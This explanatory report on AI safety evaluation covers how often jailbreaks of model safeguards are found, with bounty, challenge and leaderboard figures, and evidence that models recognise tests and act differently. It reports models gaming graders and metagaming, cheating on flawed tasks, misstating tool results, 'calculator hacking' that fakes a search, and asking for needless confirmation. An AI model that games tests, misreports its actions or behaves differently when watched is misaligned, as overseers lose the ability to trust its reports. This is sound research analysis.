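The chance of success per hour is probably not constant. It may rise as a person learns how the safeguards respond, or fall once everyone has tried the obvious ideas. If people learn, 100 hours from one attacker are more likely to succeed than one hour each from 100 attackers, and the total number of hours predicts success less well than it would if the chance were constant.

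The model also assumes that every searcher is equally skilled. If a professional tester achieves as much in an hour as an average outsider does in ten, the testers' 3,000 hours count as 30,000, and their chance of missing the technique falls from 74% to 5%. This is a good reason to hire experts, but differences in skill can also favor outsiders. A few exceptional outsiders may achieve more than thousands of casual ones, and the developer can't count on having hired those few.

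Automated red teaming, in which programs search for attacks, adds more effort than any human team could. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 (a report on the model's tests and safeguards) describes a search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. Nobody knows how many hours of human work that equals. If it equaled 30,000, the testers' total would be 33,000 hours and the chance of missing the technique would be 4%.

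Attackers can automate their searches as well. If automation multiplies everyone's effort by ten, every technique in the model effectively becomes ten times easier to find. The chance of a late discovery then falls from 74% to 5% for the 10,000-hour technique, but rises from 9.5% to 61% for the million-hour one. Automation on both sides would therefore change which techniques surface after release, but it wouldn't end late discoveries.

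Developers can keep testing after release, and OpenAI says its automated search continues while the model is in use. The developer and outsiders are then both looking for the remaining techniques. If the developer's search amounts to 25,000 hours a year and the outsiders' to 100,000, the developer finds a given remaining technique first one time in five.

The model leaves out the possibility most favourable to developers, that a single repair can block many techniques. If the 15 remaining techniques belong to three families of five, and each repair blocks a whole family, outsiders will make three discoveries instead of 15. But a repair that blocks only the reported prompt may leave the rest of its family working.

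### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic tested its classifiers against people as well as machine-written prompts. It first ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the company developed a less restrictive version.

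In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week, with eight forbidden questions on chemical weapons. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one with a technique that Anthropic judged universal and another with one it considered borderline. The company paid the four a total of $55,000, or about $15 per hour of all participants' time, so money can't have been the main motive for most of them.

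One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours suggests an average discovery time of 3,700 hours, but an estimate based on a single success is very imprecise. The 95% interval runs from about 660 hours to 146,000. If the true average was 3,700 hours, a bounty of 3,000 hours would have ended without a discovery 44% of the time. The absence of a universal jailbreak in the bounty is therefore weak evidence that the prototype was stronger than the version that people broke.

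The late successes are consistent with participants learning during the week, which would contradict the model's constant rate. Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have drawn more effort.

Anthropic names two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. With a real product, it could have watched for suspicious users and updated the classifiers, but attackers would also have had much longer than a week.

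### Later versions of the classifiers

The same company has since published results for four versions of its classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, and as universal if it did so for all eight. An answer counted as detailed if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards.

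| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Judges each reply together with its prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The change from the first version to the second comes closest here to a fix that blocks whole classes of attack. Anthropic's testers had found two classes that got past the first version, and the researchers redesigned the filter to handle both rather than training it on the particular prompts.

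The discovery rate fell by nearly three-quarters from the earliest version to the latest, but the counts are small. If the two versions had been equally vulnerable and every attempt equally likely to succeed, the production version would have accounted for at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The versions also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the payment scheme partway through. The trend is plausible, but the data don't establish its size.

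Discovery times are harder to interpret because they leave out everyone who searched and found nothing. The four universal jailbreaks against the earlier generation took 27 hours on average, by the finders' own reports, and the one against the second version took 100. In the public challenge, the winning team may have needed only a few dozen hours, but participants collectively spent 3,700 hours to produce that one success. A developer who used 27 hours as M in the discovery model would make the system look far weaker than it is.

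Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version. They found only one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreaks. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with an average of as few as 580 hours of testing per universal jailbreak found. At that rate, 100,000 hours of outside effort would produce 172 discoveries, counting repeats.

No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but expert testers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore evidence only about what people like its participants can do.

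### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. It tested whether two leading models, released six months apart, could be made to help with biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the later model's, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

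The two times measure different kinds of work. With the earlier model, the expert found and used a publicly known weakness, while the later model required a new technique. Part of the 40-fold increase may therefore come from the second developer closing a known route. That is an improvement, because most attackers will try known routes first, but it doesn't mean that inventing a technique has become 40 times harder.

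Progress elsewhere has been slower. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects, and the institute often found the same model's safeguards much easier to defeat on other subjects. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for the later GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, though with extensive inside access that ordinary attackers lack.

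These durations are hundreds of times shorter than the combined hours in Anthropic's challenge. The ratio does not measure skill, because the systems and the subjects differ, but it makes the assumption of equal skill very hard to defend.

A launch in June 2026 partly fit the discovery model. Anthropic, outside firms and two governments had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. The model went on sale on 9 June, according to AI Central's *Grounded*. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access, and the company switched the model off for all customers. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. After reviewing a demonstration, it described the results as minor, saying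 the technique had identified a few simple, already known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. If that is right, the testers' result still stands, because a narrow bypass is much less than a universal jailbreak. But the government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter, and Anthropic had an interest in playing the matter down.

### How known techniques persist

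If developers repaired every published weakness, old attack techniques would soon stop working. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, tested whether such techniques still worked. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes a collection of more than 60 publicly documented techniques and a program that combines them. The researchers ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance against each of four leading models. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

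| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert guidance | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Publicly described techniques still worked, in combination, on two of the four leading models, and a search without human judgement found some of them. The other two models withstood all of the combinations, so the weaknesses persisted because some developers had not fixed them, even though it was possible to do so. The results don't measure how many people copy such techniques or how quickly the techniques spread, which would require records of real attacks.

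The search found no universal jailbreak, so $14,200 is a lower bound on the cost of finding one by this method, not an estimate of what a determined attacker would have to pay. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor and not a ceiling, and the reported results for GPT-5.6 support this. The model withstood every combination of public techniques, but the UK institute's experts apparently needed only hours to devise new techniques.

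### Whether rising costs are enough

Few people dispute that safeguards will continue to have weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that perfect resistance to attacks is not currently possible. People disagree about whether this makes defense hopeless or whether attacks can be made to require so many resources that few people will bother.

The institute's experts have successfully attacked every system they have tested, which supports the pessimistic view. Under the discovery model, however, a finite set of weaknesses runs out if the developer repairs them and changes nothing else, so attackers can keep finding new ones indefinitely only if the system keeps changing. AI products do keep changing, and developers replace their models so often that attackers may never exhaust the weaknesses of any one of them. That could change if more of the defence came from filters that developers carry over from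 one model to the next and strengthen each time.

The optimistic view follows from the spammer's decision rule, because attackers stop when the cost exceeds the gain. Suppose a technique takes 100 hours to find and the attacker values each hour at $100, so finding it costs $10,000. Someone who hopes to gain $500 will give up, but a gang that expects to make a million dollars will not. If the gang's technique then leaks, the person hoping for $500 can use it for free until the developer fixes the weakness. High discovery costs therefore deter casual attackers only if finders keep their techniques secret or developers react quickly. OpenAI says that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a countermeasure and tests again. If nobody reports an attack, how quickly the developer learns of it depends on how well it monitors live traffic.

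Attackers can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. If two models are equally useful to them, they only have to pay the lower cost of jailbreaking, which in FAR.AI's results was $58 for a universal jailbreak rather than $14,200. Better safeguards on one model therefore help most when it can do something harmful that its competitors can't. That advantage is temporary, because building a model with a given ability gets cheaper over time, and anyone with the weights of an openly released model can remove its training to refuse at little cost.

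The UK AI Security Institute accepts all this and still sees value in the delay. It describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning that an ability exists and malicious users being able to exploit it easily. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare, for instance by repairing the software flaws that a model would help criminals find. The evidence supports this modest claim better than the claim that the rising effort needed for attacks will solve the problem. Attacks clearly take more work than before for some subjects at some companies, but six hours of expert work is not much of an obstacle to a well-funded group.

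Stronger safeguards also inconvenience ordinary users. In a month of trials on live traffic, the production classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe would have refused 0.05% of requests. At ChatGPT's volume in July 2025, that rate would have meant refusing 9 million messages a week, most of them presumably harmless.

Dalvi and colleagues set the penalty for blocking a legitimate email at 10 to 1,000 times the penalty for letting one spam email through, because a missed spam is a small nuisance. With those weights, a filter succeeds if it merely makes spamming less profitable. The weights are reversed for instructions that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a developer would accept many unnecessary refusals to prevent a single successful attack.

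## What happens when a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score can be a poor guide to its live failure rate, even when the test's mix of requests exactly matches live traffic.

Researchers look for evaluation awareness in several ways. They can show a model a conversation and ask whether it comes from a test. They can count unprompted remarks such as "this might be a test", which they call verbalised awareness, in the reasoning that many models write before answering. They can also make a situation look more or less like a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. These methods can give different results for the same model. A model may spot a test when asked but never consider the question during its work, or it may mention a test and then act as it would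 have anyway.

### Test cues as part of the input

A model recognises a test from cues in what it reads, such as an exam-style question or a customer whose details don't add up. If x means everything the model reads, it includes these cues. The chance of failure on each input, f(x), is then the same in testing and in use, but inputs with such cues occur more often in one than in the other. This is an unusual covariate shift because the model can detect it and respond to it. If x means only the user's request, f appears to differ between testing and use.

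Suppose a model fails at rate f_s when it suspects a test and at rate f_n when it does not, and that its test runs and live conversations are otherwise alike. If it suspects a test in a share a of test runs and a share b of live conversations, then

$$R_{\text{test}}-R_{\text{live}}=(a-b)\,(f_s-f_n)$$

A model that suspects every test but behaves the same regardless produces no gap, and neither does one that is equally suspicious of everybody.

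### What gave the tests away to GPT-5.2

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, using separate copies of the model as detectors. One classified each whole conversation as live traffic or a test. Another searched the written reasoning for signs that the model thought it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A third searched for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade, reward or oversee the model.

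| Conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated replies to real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for gaming the scoring rules | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
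| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in live traffic came mostly from users informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It was therefore partly detecting a type of task, since a competition problem looks the same whether an examiner or a student sends it.

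The columns differ so much that the choice of measure can change how serious the problem looks. Suppose suspecting a test changes GPT-5.2's failure rate by 10 percentage points. The gap between test and live results is then about 9.5 points if the model suspects every scheming test it can identify when asked, but 2.7 points if it suspects only the ones it mentions in its reasoning.

Importance weighting can hardly correct for such recognisable tests. The detector classified only four of the 360 runs on OpenAI-Proof QA as live traffic. For the weighted runs to match the share of live conversations that it classifies as live, each of those four would need a weight of about 85, and together they would determine 95% of the corrected score. On SWE-bench it classified no runs as live, so the weight is undefined.

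People can often spot tests too. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an experiment by Needham and colleagues in which nine models and two human reviewers judged whether 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.95 on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to do a job, and the humans scored 0.996. For plain chat, the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 and the humans 0.81. All the models guessed "test" too often. When told that a transcript was an evaluation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified whether it tested safety or ability 93% of the time.

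### Awareness that leaves no trace in the reasoning

A model's written reasoning may omit what influenced its answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the internal activity of six openly released models after prompts announcing a real user and after prompts announcing an AI evaluator. For each model, the average difference served as a scale from "live" to "test". At each model's best layer, this scale separated WildChat messages from questions in an honesty test much better than chance.

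However, the models rarely mentioned being tested. A judging model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Prompts that looked most test-like in a model's internal activity were hardly more likely than others to draw a remark about testing, with all correlations below 0.19. When the researchers pushed the internal activity towards the "test" end of the scale, the models mentioned tests more often, so this activity can influence what they write. The scale may still partly reflect the style of the prompts, because WildChat messages and honesty questions differ in many ways besides whether they are tests.

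Rates of verbalised awareness also depend on the judge's instructions. Heidari and colleagues told their judge to choose the lower category when in doubt, whereas *Value Leakage* (2026) told its judge to count even hedged remarks as awareness. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that a model mistook a test for real use. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe.

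### Six models that did worse in the test

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that, at OpenAI, models behaved worse in a safety test than in live use. The usual worry is the reverse, that a model will behave well when tested and badly afterwards. They studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do, and compared six models' success in the test with their success in live situations that called for a comparable decision.

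Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report in Spanish, compares results from a test of whether agents respect warnings with live cases from de-identified records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six models succeeded less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of live ones.

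Those live rates are far higher than the 0.018% for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT. The models and detectors may differ, but the choice of conversations probably matters too. An agent that has just run into a warning has more reason to suspect a test than a chatbot asked for a recipe.

The models' behaviour was strongly associated with what they inferred the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they inferred that it was about resisting prompt injection. The overall success rate was 46.1%.

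Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in text an agent will read, such as a web page or a file, hoping the agent will obey them. Suppose an agent is tidying a folder and finds a note reading "Do not delete these files". The agent should leave the files alone if the warning is genuine, but it may delete them if it thinks an examiner planted the note to see whether stray text can divert it from its task, because it would then believe that deleting them passes the test.

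The causation could also run the other way, since a model already inclined to delete the files might call the warning an injection to justify deleting them. Hsu and Arnesen therefore intervened by changing what the model was told. Telling it that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its success. Success rose substantially when they named the correct objective and fell substantially when they named an incorrect one.

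The plain announcement may have had no effect because the models already mentioned a test in most runs. If those rates also applied to the intervention, the announcement would have told the models something new in at most 16% to 43% of runs. But to explain the biggest gap, 37.4 points, suspicion alone would have to lower success by at least 47 points, because the share of runs that mentioned a test differed between testing and live use by at most 79 points for any model. An effect that large should have been visible when the researchers announced the test.

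Telling a model what a test measures provides stronger evidence, but it is also close to giving an instruction, because a model told that a test measures respect for warnings has in effect been reminded to respect them. The result shows that beliefs about the objective can change behaviour, but a model's own uncertain guess may have a smaller effect.

The researchers acknowledge that they matched test and live cases only approximately. Warnings in real projects may be clearer, or following them may take the agent less time, and either would raise live success without any evaluation awareness. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this "eval-deployment mismatch" and notes that it can occur even when a model believes the test is real. Six models from one company are also too few to establish how general the result is. The largest gaps occurred in the models that most often mentioned a wrong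 objective, which fits the explanation, but a pattern across six models could easily have other causes.

OpenAI reports that models with higher test scores still tended to do better in live use. A developer might therefore ignore the absolute scores and use the test only to compare models. That works only when the scores differ widely, because the gap between test and live results varied by 27 points across models. If model C succeeds in 80% of live cases but scores 37 points lower on the test, and model D succeeds in 65% but scores 10 points lower, D comes out ahead on the test, 55% to 43%.

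### Models that behave better when they suspect a test

Other experiments suggest that models behave better when they think they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing evaluation awareness from models increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced that behaviour. The literature review in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) attributes a similar result to Schoen and colleagues, who added or removed passages about testing in a model's written reasoning. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom's finding that models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely.

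In a small experiment, telling two of Anthropic's models that they were in a test greatly reduced cheating in one and barely changed it in the other. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This comparison covers a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

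Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark of temptations to cheat, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. It may therefore have learned to avoid temptations that look planted, without being much more honest in general.

### Whether guesses about scoring explain both results

These findings are compatible if models act on a guess about what the examiner rewards. In a test for scheming, the desired behaviour is usually obvious, so a model that suspects a test behaves better. When a warning might be a safeguard or an attack, a model can recognise the test, try to pass it and fail because it guessed wrong.

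Hsu and Arnesen's success rates can show how a test score might overstate or understate live success, depending on how often the model guesses the objective correctly. Suppose a model always guesses one of the two objectives, succeeding 61.3% of the time when it guesses right and 22.8% when it guesses wrong. Suppose also that it would succeed 50% of the time if it suspected nothing (an invented figure). If it guesses right in 90% of runs, its test score is 57.5%, which overstates its live success. If it guesses right in 30% of runs, its score is 34.4%, which understates it. The score matches live success when the model guesses right in about 71% of runs.

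Results from other models fit this account. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. A single measure of evaluation awareness would combine these two beliefs, even though they are associated with opposite behaviour.

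*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a more extreme case. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but it would help if the prompt said its work would be graded and a grader was visible in its environment.

Training could produce this tendency. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes that this teaches models to do whatever they believe the grader will score highly. If so, a model's behaviour should depend more on its beliefs about the grader as training goes on. Researchers can test this by giving the model opposing beliefs about the grader and comparing how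 it behaves.

In OpenAI's March 2026 post on metagaming, Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a model that correctly recognises an alignment test but concludes that it will be rewarded for following instructions, including the dangerous ones it is supposed to refuse. They also told a model that a high score on a question-and-answer test would prevent its release. Over one stretch of training, its reasoning showed increasing awareness of evaluation. This increase did not appear when the model was told that a low score would prevent its release. Awareness therefore depended on what the model stood to lose, as well as on how artificial the test looked.

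Models' guesses about a test's objective can't explain every result. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 received the same added line, but only one of them changed its behaviour much. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that adding or removing remarks about a test had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. Some models may not act on their suspicions. A more decisive experiment would give the same models both a scheming test and a warnings test, and vary only each test's apparent objective. If models do act on the objective they guess, making the desired behaviour obvious should raise scores on both tests, and a misleading objective should lower them.

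### Whether a test's realism expires

In its December 2026 post, OpenAI claims that more capable models are better at spotting synthetic data, inconsistent tool replies and obstacles that seem designed to test them. Newer models may therefore recognise tests that earlier models did not. The company adds that its simulations of live use have the same problem when they include made-up tool replies.

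Several measurements suggest that newer models are more aware of being tested. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説*, a Japanese news summary, describes a chart in which newer or higher-tier models showed more evaluation awareness on every evaluation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Reviewers at Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse.

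The training of OpenAI's o3 provides a cleaner comparison because the model and the type of test stayed the same. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the share of samples in which o3's reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over one stretch of training, although the training included no alignment tests. In the cases they checked, longer reasoning did not explain the related rise in metagaming.

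A model that suspects tests more often than its predecessor may have become more suspicious of everything, rather than better at recognising tests. Suppose an old model suspects a test in 30% of test runs and 5% of live conversations, while a new one does so in 60% and 40%. On an even mix of the two, the old model is right 62.5% of the time and the new one 60%. The new model suspects a test twice as often in test runs, but is slightly worse at telling tests from live use. To show that a test has lost its realism, a developer would have to run successive models on the same test and on comparable live conversations, and find that the gap between the two rates of suspicion had grown.

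A fall in the rate of metagaming is also hard to interpret. In a test that tempts o3 to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of that stretch of training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

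OpenAI's claim is plausible for carefully built tests, but many tests were never very realistic. GPT-5.2 could already identify almost every run in the older suites as a test. In Needham and colleagues' experiment, which used different transcripts, human reviewers were nearly perfect at telling tests of agents from real use, though less reliable on plain chat. Greater ability also does not always make a model more aware that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was, and that removing instructions to reflect from the system prompt eliminated it even in capable models. Adding convincing names and dates to a scenario may therefore help less than giving the agent a job that someone would really want done.

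A test with no flaws can also become recognisable, because later models may read about it during training. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing descriptions of particular tests and oversight methods from the training text of potentially dangerous models. Cam says the argument rests mostly on intuition so far. Such filtering would keep a model from reading about a known test, but the model could still notice an implausible obstacle in a new one.

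## Predicting and catching failures with real traffic

Before a developer replaces the model behind a chatbot, the current model's conversations provide a large sample of what users really send. Deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues describe in five steps, uses those conversations to forecast how often the new model will misbehave.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the conversation prefix) and delete everything after it.
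2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run a program that searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the instructions that a grading model follows for each kind, and count. The share of replies that the grader marks is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on live traffic and compare the two rates.

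In the formula for the failure rate, P is how common each input is in the old traffic, and f is how often the new model fails. The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. If the new model had answered an earlier message differently, the user might have written something else next. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

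The last step compares the forecast with the grader's later count, so if the grader misses the same kinds of failures both times, the two numbers can match even though both are too low.

### OpenAI's test on the GPT-5 models

In June 2026 the researchers published a test of the method on the reasoning versions of GPT-5 and three of its successors. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate and help with violent crime. Most of the others covered dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact, but finalised those for GPT-5.4 before any of them had looked at the live results.

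The simulation did best at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among 13 cases of forbidden content whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 (92%), compared with seven (54%) for OpenAI's deliberately hard prompts. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, so most of this evidence comes from retrospective forecasts.

Three of the hard prompts' six errors were on extremism, where every model scored a perfect 0%, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the hard prompts predicted seven of ten changes correctly, and the simulation predicted nine. Those three errors still matter because extremist content in live traffic became 5.6 times as common from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 while the test score stayed at zero. With the dishonesty categories included, the simulation was right on 84% of changes of this size.

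The forecasts of actual rates for GPT-5.4 were much more uneven. The figures below are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
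| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate its tools' results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, which a developer could not have guessed from the old rate. Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found afterwards that a simulation would have revealed it before that model's release. Their forecast for GPT-5.4, however, was badly wrong. They predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but it tripled, and the live rate was 21 times the forecast.

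OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. It also says that the method, as tested, can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

### The comparison with assuming no change

A developer without a simulation could assume that every rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, this assumption has a median error of 1.53, calculated from the published rates, compared with 1.47 for the simulation. The simulation's typical forecast was therefore only slightly more accurate.

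The researchers had planned a formal test of which was more accurate. If a forecast gives the rate of some behaviour as q and the observed rate is k, its penalty is

$$-\left[k\ln q+(1-k)\ln(1-q)\right]$$

The penalty is smallest when q equals k. An error by a given factor is penalised about a hundred times as heavily for a behaviour that occurs 200 times in 100,000 replies as for one that occurs twice. The researchers averaged the difference between the two methods' penalties over all the categories. They then calculated the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the simulation if neither method were better. A low p-value is evidence that the simulation is the better method.

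| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | p-value against unchanged rates | p-value against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed on 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised on 20 April, after release but before the team saw the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final p-value of 0.66 does not support the claim that the simulation beats the assumption of no change. The simulation's average penalty was slightly higher.

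The April revision followed improvements to the simulation. The later corrections fixed two mistakes that the team noticed only after seeing the results. The team had entered GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was, and had miscalculated the estimates from hard prompts. Williams and colleagues therefore say that the 0.047 should not count as confirmation. The team made only the March forecasts entirely before release, and those did not clearly beat either alternative.

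These results don't settle whether the simulation is better, because they depend heavily on a few common behaviours. The simulation is behind on average, but excluding made-up facts from the comparison would put it ahead, and excluding misstated tool results would put it further behind.

The researchers point out that the simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation because it includes only categories where the old rate was wrong by at least that much. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change that much.

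How often forecasts of large changes come true is more useful for deciding whether to release a model. In eight categories, the forecast rate differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the direction of change was right in five. In the other three (harassment, made-up facts and calculator hacking), the forecast was for a fall but the rate rose, so a developer who relied on it would have been wrongly reassured. To judge direction, the researchers simulate the old model as well as the new one, which may avoid some of these errors because any bias common to both simulations cancels out.

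The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% and 54% figures but leaves out the comparison with unchanged rates and the 21-fold prediction error. Its readers would expect more from the method than the GPT-5.4 results justify.

### Unfaithful environments and changed prompts

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated set-up differs from the live product, or because users have begun to send different messages. To separate the two, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own live traffic once they had it. Let S_old be GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's traffic, which is the forecast, and S_new its simulated rate on its own traffic. Then

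$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{live rate}}=\underbrace{\frac{S_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{new}}}}_{\text{changed prompts}}\times\underbrace{\frac{S_{\text{new}}}{\text{live rate}}}_{\text{unfaithful environment}}$$

The two errors can cancel out. If the older prompts double the forecast and a flaw in the set-up halves it, the forecast is right by luck.

The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfectly realistic, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they say they have since fixed.

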